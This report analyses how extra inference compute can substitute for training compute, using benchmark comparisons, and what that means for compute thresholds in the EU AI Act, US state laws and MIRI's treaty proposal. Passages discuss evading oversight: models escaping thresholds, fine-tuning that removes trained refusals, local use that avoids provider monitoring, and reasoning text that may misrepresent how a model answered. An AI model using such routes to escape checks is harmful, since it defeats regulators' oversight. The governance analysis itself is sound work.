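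Inkling-Small is small in computation but not in memory. At 16 bits, its weights take about 552 GB, too much for a home computer or a single data-center chip. The effort curves also leave out the work of reading the cache, so they may overstate the savings on long answers.

### Who gains from a small model

Small models are most useful to people who can't run or access a larger one. Someone with a 24 GB card can't load the uncompressed 32B programming model, but can run the 7B version and let it try eight times. If tests can identify a correct program within a few attempts, this may even be faster than using the 32B model. Heavier procedures such as PaCoRe can also run on that card if the user is willing to wait overnight for one answer.

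Some users can't use a hosted model, even at 16 cents, so they may accept a higher cost and slower answers from a small model on their own computers. They include hospitals and law firms that aren't allowed to send private records to an outside company. Others lack a reliable internet connection or live where the provider of a larger model doesn't offer its service.

Long reasoning on rented chips is usually poor value for people who can use a hosted model. Renting eight H100s to run an 8B model on a single problem makes even less sense, because their combined 640 GB of memory can hold Qwen3-235B, whose weights take about 470 GB at 16 bits.

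## How much extra inference replaces a tenfold cut in training

The comparisons so far involve particular pairs of models, and the results range from clear wins for the small model to clear losses. Two studies estimate more generally how much more inference it takes to get the same score after a tenfold cut in training compute. Both find that it takes roughly 10 to 100 times more, within limits. But the newer study counts tokens instead of computation, which overstates the extra computation needed.

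### Exchange rates for five techniques

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, compared techniques that reduce either training or inference compute by using more of the other. Their rule of thumb is that each technique can cut training compute by about one order of magnitude if inference compute rises by somewhat more than one. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reprints their estimates of how far each technique can take this trade. The table converts these estimates to multiples, and its last column gives the average exchange rate they imply.

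| Technique | Largest saving in training | Extra inference needed | Inference per tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 100 times |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times | 28 times |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 40 times | 40 times | 10 times |
| Leaving a model unpruned | about 10 times | about 10 times | about 10 times |
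| Training a larger model on less text | 16 times | 5 times | 4 times |

In the last two rows, the developer saves training compute by running a larger model than necessary, so only the methods in the first three rows can help a small model. Repeated attempts with a check that uses little compute have the worst rate but by far the longest range. Jones's Hex networks, which needed 15 times as much search after a tenfold cut in training, fall between the second and third rows. The table has no figure for chain of thought, which has since become the main way of using extra inference.

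On a plot with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, the combinations that give the same score form a rough L. Near the corner, a developer can trade one for the other. Along the upright arm, the model has had so little training that even a huge increase in inference barely makes up for a further cut. Along the flat arm, the model already uses so little inference that more training barely reduces the amount it needs.

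The scaling law that Roberts and colleagues fitted to their small models shows why such a limit can arise. It predicts an error measure from the number of parameters N, training tokens D and attempts k:

- error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The other letters are constants. More attempts shrink only the last term. Suppose the two training terms add up to 0.2 and the last term is 0.6, for a total of 0.8. Suppose also that the training sum and the last term each halve when their own compute rises tenfold. After a tenfold cut in training, the training terms add up to 0.4, and about four times as many attempts bring the total back to 0.8. After another tenfold cut, the training terms alone add up to 0.8, so no number of attempts can bring the total back to 0.8.

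### 1.6 million tokens against 111,300

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) looks for the same trade-off in published test results. It sorts models into bands by estimated training compute and by the total tokens they generated on a benchmark, then averages the ten best scores in each combination of bands. The analysis was a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed a treaty with limits on training compute.

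On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP reached 70% at 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 reached it at 111,300. The benchmark has 198 questions, so that is about 8,100 tokens per question against 560, if each run covered every question once. The post calls the difference 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its own figures give less:

- 1,600,000 / 111,300 = 14.4
- log₁₀(14.4) = 1.16

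A difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude is a factor of 25, so the models with less training would have used 2.8 million tokens. Rounding can't explain the gap. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the post reports a factor of about ten for a similar difference in training.

Even the 14.4 figure is imprecise, because each band of training compute is half an order of magnitude wide. The models being compared could differ in training compute by as little as a factor of 3 or as much as a factor of 32. Offsetting a tenfold cut in training would take about 200 times as many tokens if the difference is a factor of 3, and about 6 times as many if it is a factor of 32.

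### From tokens to compute

A model with less training compute usually has fewer active parameters, so each of its tokens takes less computation. How much less depends on what the developer cut. By the 6ND and 2N rules, 14.4 times as many tokens means:

- 1.4 times the inference compute, if the model is ten times smaller and trains on the same text
- 4.5 times, if the model and its training text both shrink by a factor of 3.2
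- 14.4 times, if the model stays the same size and trains on a tenth of the text

The middle case follows from the usual advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Attention to earlier tokens matters little at these lengths. By the formula in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025), it adds about 8% to the compute for an 8,100-token answer in a standard model with an internal width of 4,096.

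At the middle rate, a tenfold cut in training lowers total compute only if the model gets fairly little use. The cut saves 90% of the training compute but adds 3.5 times the original inference compute, so inference must originally have used less than about a quarter as much compute as training. Epoch AI argues that a developer trying to minimize total compute should split it roughly equally between training and inference. Starting from that split, the cut would more than double the total.

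### Comparing the best models in each band

Each point on Ruiloba Portilla's curves averages different models, so the curves don't follow one model as it gets more tokens. How much a model writes depends largely on how its developers trained it, so moving along a curve from few tokens to many often means moving from older models that answer directly to newer ones that reason at length. The newer models also benefit from better data and training methods, and some small ones learned from larger models whose compute isn't included in the small models' totals.

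This probably makes extra inference look more powerful than it is. The models with more training used 560 tokens per question, so they can't have reasoned for long, while the models with less training wrote enough for a real chain of thought. If the models with less training were also newer, some of their success came from better training. An older model with the same training compute would then have needed more than 14.4 times as many tokens, or might never have reached 70%. According to the post, scores at a given number of tokens rise from one half-year to the next.

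Taking the ten best scores also distorts the comparison, because a band with more models is likely to have a better top ten. Ruiloba Portilla notes that there are too few results to separate the effects of training compute, tokens and release date. The training figures for most closed models are also outside estimates. Snell and colleagues avoided most of these problems by comparing models trained on the same text, but they measured only one pair.

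### Two models released on the same day

OpenAI's gpt-oss models offer a cleaner comparison, because they came out together and had similar training. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours to train and the smaller one almost ten times less. Ruiloba Portilla uses estimates that put the ratio at nine. But the 20b model has 3.6 billion active parameters and the 120b model 5.1 billion, so the smaller model uses only 30% less computation per token despite the ninefold cut in training.

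Ruiloba Portilla compared how much each model's score rose for a tenfold increase in tokens. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one. On τ²-bench, which tests customer-service tasks with tools, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models gain more from extra tokens on harder and longer tasks, while smaller models gain more on easier ones, where larger models already do well.

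These ratios are sensitive to small changes in score because each slope comes from only two measurements, one at low effort and one at high effort. If the small model gained 1 point and the large one 5.15, one more point for the small model would halve the ratio.

OpenAI's own scores show more directly where extra reasoning can make up for less training. Both models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort.

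| Benchmark | 20b, low | 20b, high | 120b, low | 120b, medium | 120b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, no tools | 37.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.4 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 52.6 | 62.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, no tools | 56.8 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| MMLU (questions from many school and university subjects) | 80.4 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| HealthBench | 40.4 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 55.9 | 57.6 |

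On competition mathematics and software issues, the small model at high effort beat the large one at medium effort. On GPQA Diamond, it scored between the large model's low and medium settings. On MMLU and HealthBench, its best score was below the large model's worst. The amount of extra inference that would replace training for health conversations can't be measured at these settings, because nearly all of the small model's extra reasoning was wasted. A factor of 14 from GPQA Diamond would overstate the extra inference needed on AIME and greatly understate it on HealthBench.

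### Diminishing returns and plateaus

Returns to inference can diminish without reaching a plateau, where more tokens would add no accuracy. OpenAI reports that on most tasks the gpt-oss models' accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points, a model using 1,000 tokens needs 9,000 more to gain the first 10 points and another 90,000 to gain the next 10.

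Ruiloba Portilla finds plateaus in every release period. In most periods, the model that wrote the most tokens didn't get the best score. But these were different models, so the result doesn't show that the best one would have stopped improving with a larger token budget. Top scorers have also generally used more tokens over time.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a plateau may mean either that extra inference doesn't help or that the test's rules prevent the model from using it. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the token limits for AI agents. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Around 8% of the cybersecurity tasks were solved only when agents had at least 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, however, every model leveled off within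 its usual budget, much as gpt-oss-20b did. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where agents can check their own work.

AISI also found that newer models gain more from the same increase in tokens. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, similarly notes that new models reach some scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached however much was spent. The earlier models are on the vertical arm of the L-shaped curve.

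### Scaling past what the model saw in training

These differences may come from how much compute per task a model used while learning to reason. During reinforcement learning, a model's chains of thought have a maximum length. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organization Forethought, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that improve only up to this length from models that keep improving beyond it, an ability Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

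If the longest reasoning chains in training had 100,000 tokens, early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 would probably have gained nothing from using a million tokens. A model with compute extrapolation would still be improving at that length. Tillman thinks AI companies began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can easily check its progress.

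Tillman starts the extrapolation at N, the level where tasks using no more than N account for 99% of the training compute, so that a few unusually long tasks don't change the starting point. The slope is the share of the earlier trend that continues past N, and the ceiling is the multiple of N at which the score stops rising. If a model scores 60% at N = 100,000 tokens and the earlier trend predicts 70% at a million, an actual score of 65% means a slope of 0.5. If the score stops rising at 2 million tokens, the ceiling is 20. Outsiders can't calculate either number for most leading models, because companies don't publish how much compute they use per task in training.

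Some developers of small models publish the lengths of their training answers, and their models seem to extrapolate poorly to longer ones. For example, the fine-tuned model behind QED-Nano mostly repeated itself when its answers ran far longer than its training examples. PaCoRe used 28 times as many tokens per problem as its longest training answer, but only by combining many reasoning chains, and it needed extra training to combine them well.

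If compute extrapolation depends on expensive training, replacing the same cut in training takes more inference as token budgets grow. At 8,000 tokens per question, both models are within the range they trained on, and the small one can catch up by writing more. At a million tokens, the large model may still be improving after the small one has stopped. More inference then can't make up for the missing training, because the small model needs that training to use the extra tokens well. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, likewise credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to reason better at length. AISI's results fit this, but they compare newer models with older ones, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from model size or training cost.

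The training may not take much compute for a small model, though. Suppose an 8B model makes 16 attempts at each of 5,000 problems, about as many problems as in QED-Nano's training, and writes a million tokens per attempt. Writing the attempts and learning from them would take about 5 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual rules of thumb. If each attempt were one unbroken text, attention over all the earlier tokens would raise this to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, still only about 3% of the compute used to train Qwen3-8B. A real project might need many more attempts, but the main obstacle may be learning from such long attempts when the only signal is a single noisy reward at the end. If a larger model masters the skill first, a small one might learn some of it through distillation.

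## Laws and treaty proposals that count only training compute

Several laws use training compute to identify the AI models that need extra scrutiny. If inference can replace part of a training run, these laws may miss models that can do the same things as the ones they cover. In February 2025, Ord warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this "threatens to break this entire approach". By October, Ord had softened the claim in a revised version for the research group GovAI, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, arguing that inference complicates thresholds but governments needn't abandon them.

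### Where the lines are

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold than the American laws. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators presume if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, track serious incidents and keep the model secure (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*).

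In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on taking office in 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, use the same threshold. In California, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

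MIRI's proposed treaty would go much further. As Ruiloba Portilla describes it, developers would have to declare any training run above 10^22 FLOP and get approval for it, and runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run.

The next table applies these lines to models from earlier comparisons. The DeepSeek-R1 figure comes from *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's poster at ICML 2026, and the gpt-oss figures are the estimates Ruiloba Portilla used.

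| Model | Training FLOP | Under MIRI's treaty | Above the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.6 × 10^23 | needs approval | no |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 × 10^23 | needs approval | no |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | illegal | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10^24 | illegal | no |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | illegal | no |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | illegal | yes |

None of them reaches 10^26 operations of training compute. The treaty would have stopped Alibaba from training even Qwen3-8B, whose base version became PaCoRe-8B, but it couldn't recall copies people have already downloaded.

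### Inference that the rules already count

The existing thresholds all leave out the compute used to run a finished model, but not all of them leave out inference during development. Ansari's description of them in *Beyond Training* (2026) as all "silent on inference" is therefore only partly true. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article that Pistillo co-wrote, the AI Act counts compute from any activity "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. If a developer has a model solve a million problems and then trains on the solutions, the compute used to solve them counts. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The revoked US order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

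Counting the compute for synthetic data and fine-tuning hardly changes the total for small models. Frontier models wrote about 60 billion tokens of training examples for PaCoRe-8B. If those models used 40 billion active parameters, generating the examples took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, and fine-tuning took about 8 × 10^21. Adding both to the compute for Qwen3-8B gives only about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the EU threshold. Including the compute used to train the frontier models themselves would make a difference, but Pistillo and Villalobos find no rule for this kind of reuse in the AI Act.

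Counting synthetic data matters more if a developer repeats the process many times. Ord describes a loop in which a model uses extra inference to produce better answers, a new model learns to give those answers directly, and the new model then repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. With search it reached a rating of 5,185, far above the best human players, and even without search it played at a professional level. As of October 2025, Ord had seen no laboratory do this successfully with general language models, but rStar-Math had already done it on a small scale in mathematics, over four rounds. Its data generation took at most about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is negligible under the AI Act but close to MIRI's limit for post-training.

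The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, and it can change the compute threshold. Ord points out that SB 53 doesn't allow regulators to classify models by capability.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how developers can comply with the Act, also requires them to consider inference compute when they assess risks. It lists test-time compute among the settings that developers should adjust to bring out a model's full abilities. But these evaluations apply only to models already classed as posing systemic risk. Heavy inference can therefore change how a developer tests a covered model, and it could give the Commission a reason to designate another model as posing systemic risk, but it never brings a model under the rules automatically.

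### The loophole argument

The worry about inference depends on four premises:

1. The law classifies models by training compute.
2. With enough inference, a model below the threshold can do what a model above it can do.
3. People without much money can supply that inference.
4. Regulators wouldn't notice.

Pistillo and Villalobos mainly consider a developer who trains less and uses more inference to stay below the training-compute threshold. Ord also considers a user who takes a finished model and runs it very heavily on a few important tasks. The laws place their duties on developers, so a user who downloads a small model and gives it a thousand attempts hasn't evaded any. The gap in the law is that nobody had to test the model for dangerous abilities before its release.

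Defenders have practical reasons for classifying models by training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that developers can estimate it before training and regulators can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, because only a few developers can afford to cross it. Capability tests are harder to use because someone has to build the model and choose the right tests first. The article describes a threshold as a filter that triggers closer examination, not as a measure of danger. A filter can miss some models and still be useful, as long as regulators have another way to reach them. The EU has one but California doesn't, so the first premise is stronger in California.

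### Crossing the line with inference

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference and performs like a model trained with 10^27. This follows from a rule of thumb in the February essay:

- effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

If each order of magnitude of extra inference compute counts as 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, a model with 10^24 of training compute and 4 orders of magnitude of extra inference has a total of 10^26.8. But Ord takes the 0.7 from a range of 0.5 to 1, so the total for the same model could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28.

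Pistillo and Villalobos estimate more cautiously that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, after which most abilities stop improving. On those figures, Ord's model would reach only the 10^26 level. It could go further in mathematics and programming, where they estimate a reduction of 1,000 to 10,000 times, but that takes 100,000 to a million times as much inference. The two sets of estimates aren't independent, because both rely on Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 work, which predates reasoning models.

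Liu and colleagues' experiments offer more direct evidence. With search, Llama 3.2 3B, which is far below the EU threshold, outscored Llama 3.1 405B, which is above it. This result was limited to mathematics, and the larger model answered each question only once.

Piochi's example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 with about a third of the training compute that the EU threshold allows. This shows that a model below the threshold can equal a leading system. It is weaker evidence about the effect of inference compute, because o1 also reasons at length and OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute. Better training could explain the match just as well.

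Large models also gain from test-time compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training scored higher at every token budget, and concluded that thresholds remain workable. Ord likewise expects the most capable systems to keep using a lot of training compute. This is good reason to think a threshold will still catch the strongest models. It doesn't settle whether models below the threshold are safe, because that depends on their absolute ability rather than their rank. Ruiloba Portilla's data also leaves out repeated attempts with a checker, the method with the longest range in Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates.

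Regulators worry more about cyberattacks and weapons than about contest mathematics. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, so someone with a copy of the target system can check many attempts automatically. In AISI's tests, very large token budgets helped agents with some cybersecurity tasks. Extra inference compute seems less likely to help in Ord's example of misuse, where someone seeks information about chemical or biological weapons. A small model can't use reasoning to recover facts it never stored, and checking a biological procedure takes a laboratory. However, none of the comparisons between small and large models tested weapons knowledge, so this conclusion extrapolates from their results on factual and health questions. A model with web search might do better.

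### What someone with little money still needs

The arithmetic for a single task costs surprisingly little, even at Ord's factor of 10,000. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 91 billion parameters. The calculation for one question goes like this:

- one answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 91 billion × 1,000 = 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP
- 10,000 times as much inference: 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP
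- time on an H100 chip at peak speed: about 31 minutes, or roughly $1.80 at the rental price used earlier

The real cost would be higher, perhaps much higher, because chips often wait for memory. Even so, an ordinary budget could cover a few dozen questions. After about 550,000 questions, inference would have used more compute than training.

Because the cost per task is low, the user Ord describes is a more plausible threat than a developer who deliberately keeps training compute below the legal threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that a company selling a model to millions of people would have to pay for the extra inference on every request. Training a better model is usually cheaper for that company, even with the legal duties.

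The user still needs a good model that somebody else has trained and released, which limits what the loophole adds. If DeepSeek-R1 is free to download, a person who can rent enough chips to run it has little reason to build an elaborate search around an 8B model. The small model matters mainly to people who can't get the hardware to run a larger one, or who want to avoid the records that renting it creates.

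Finding a good verifier may be harder than paying for the test-time compute, especially for plans or persuasive writing, which no program can check.

Using more inference effectively also takes skill. Ord notes that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much inference might not be able to use most of it, because getting past a plateau can take substantial research. PaCoRe-8B and QED-Nano needed special training first, but the training methods have been published, and models that reason at length now come ready to use. The third premise therefore holds for a small group with technical experience and a task whose results it can check, but is much less convincing for an untrained person who leaves a model running overnight.

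### What regulators could see

Even at peak speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.8 million hours of H100 time. Very few customers buy that much computing, so a regulator can ask the companies that supply it who those customers are. An hour of inference on one chip looks like any other small rental. Inference can also be spread over many data centers, and Ord expects this to make customer checks and export controls on chips less effective at limiting who has access to AI.

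Counting eligible models isn't easy either. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but hundreds trained with more than 10^23, a level at which heavy inference might make a difference in mathematics and programming. A regulator would have to watch how people used all of them.

Regulators can still learn what a model might do without watching each use. Developers of small models publish benchmark scores to attract users, and often include scores achieved with extra inference. For example, published results show that PaCoRe-8B tied with GPT-5 on a mathematics contest. The Commission could use such results when it decides which models to designate. Regulators still cannot see private fine-tuning or private use, so the fourth premise is right about individual uses but underestimates what regulators can learn about released models.

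### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26

Some Claude models that advanced the frontier fall below the threshold of 10^26 training operations in the American laws. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026).

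Better training methods weaken thresholds for a different reason than inference does. They produce a better model from the same training compute, and the improvement applies to every question without extra compute per answer. A law that counted every token of inference would still not account for this improvement. Ansari says that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year on the hardest benchmarks. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years.

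According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face fell outside the rules because they relied only on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to cover more Claude models and to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals.

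*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls these figures bad news for treaties that depend on verifying compute. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, such as Claude Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26. MIRI's proposed ban also starts a hundred times lower, at 10^24. If better training methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the amount needed to match today's frontier models would take a little over four years to fall from 10^26 to 10^24, or less if those models already need well under 10^26.

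### Adding inference to the total

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend converting heavy inference into equivalent training compute and adding it to the model's total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP for inference. If the developer uses 10^15 instead, the increase counts as two orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model is treated as a 10^26 FLOP model and falls under the AI Act.

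The example has two problems. An increase from 10^11 to 10^15 is four orders of magnitude, but the paper counts three. More seriously, the paper defines inference compute as the amount used for a whole request, but 10^11 FLOP is roughly what a model of this size uses for a single token. An ordinary 1,000-token answer already takes about 10^14 FLOP. Under a literal reading of the rule, a model would cross the threshold by writing a few paragraphs. A workable version would have to define a normal answer for each kind of task.

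Ord has a deeper objection to including inference in a threshold. Current thresholds identify models that might be dangerous, whoever uses them. If a threshold included inference, a model's legal status would depend on how each person used it. The same model could be legal on one computer and restricted on another, and its developer couldn't know in advance whether it would be restricted.

### A lower threshold for reasoning models

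Ord's alternative would still tie the rule to the model. It would cover any model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, plus any model above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, whose developer has trained it to make good use of large amounts of inference compute. A regulator could check both conditions before release.

The rule would cover DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. It would miss gpt-oss-20b, although that model at high effort beat gpt-oss-120b at medium effort on competition mathematics. The second condition excludes fewer models than it did when Ord proposed it, because developers now routinely train models to reason at length. The rule is therefore close to an ordinary threshold of 10^24. It would bring in many small developers and lack the clear line that makes thresholds easy to apply.

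It also leaves open who is responsible when one company trains a base model and another trains it further to reason. The second step can take very little compute, as it did for PaCoRe-8B. A law could place the duties on whoever does the second step, but if the base model can be downloaded, that might be an anonymous user.

Distillation needs its own rule because it accounts for a large part of how small models caught up. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either covering any model whose teacher is above the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for models that learned from others. In the EU, the lowered threshold would be 10^24 FLOP, and PaCoRe-8B would be just above it. Piochi proposes that developers disclose which models theirs learned from, which a regulator would need to know under either option.

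### Tests at several budgets

Piochi proposes that developers declare the most reasoning a customer can request in one call and test for dangerous abilities at that maximum. A test at one modest setting can miss what a model can do with more tokens. Testing at several settings is better because it shows whether the score has leveled off. If a model solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks with 100,000 tokens, 20% with a million and 30% with 10 million, then 30% probably isn't its limit.

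A maximum for each call can be misleading, though. PaCoRe-8B, for example, got past its per-call limit by making 37 calls for each problem. Piochi recognizes that agents make the problem worse, since one task may involve hundreds of calls. The declaration should therefore cover the whole task, including repeated attempts and any program that checks them.

Developers of downloadable models can't limit how much compute people use for inference. Piochi proposes that they instead publish information about inference in the model's documentation. Developers could also test the model at a budget that a determined user could afford, and this needn't be expensive for a few hundred tasks.

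Third, Piochi proposes that companies keep the model's reasoning text in high-risk uses so that auditors can read it. The text may help them reconstruct what happened, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

These measures could become technical additions to the EU's code of practice. They would improve the evaluation of covered models but do less to close the loophole, because developers below the threshold have no duty to run the tests. Regulators could instead classify models by their results at a high inference budget. Ord says the AI Act would allow this, but someone would first have to choose which of the many smaller models to test. Training compute is still useful for that selection, with a lower threshold than the one that triggers the full duties.

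### Records kept by compute providers

Companies that rent out chips or sell access to models could record who uses large amounts of inference. Many of the tools for this already exist. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and found that 15 already had a commercial basis. The companies count tokens for billing, know which account sent a request, and can limit or suspend a customer.

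Ansari then rated each measure against different opponents. Thirteen of the 20 were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against a user with the resources of a state. Three offered partial protection against a state that runs models on its own hardware, and the other 17 were inadequate. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgments. A second person rated how ready seven of the measures were for use and agreed with Ansari on five.

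Fine-tuning, which changes a model's parameters, can also remove its trained refusals, although the company hosting the model can still filter its output or close the account. A person who runs a downloaded model at home avoids those controls too, and doesn't need a state's resources to do so. Ansari treats this case as outside the main ratings because local use has no shared monitoring system.

Records also reveal the amount of inference more easily than its purpose. Two million tokens could come from a mathematics student, a company's coding agent or someone looking for a weakness in a bank's software. Telling them apart would mean examining what people ask, which Ansari compares to surveillance of communications. A provider that only rents out chips may not even know how many tokens a customer generates.

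Ansari falls back on hardware controls for people who run models themselves. These controls could limit access to large clusters of data-center chips, but they would do little to restrict an 8B model running on a consumer graphics card.
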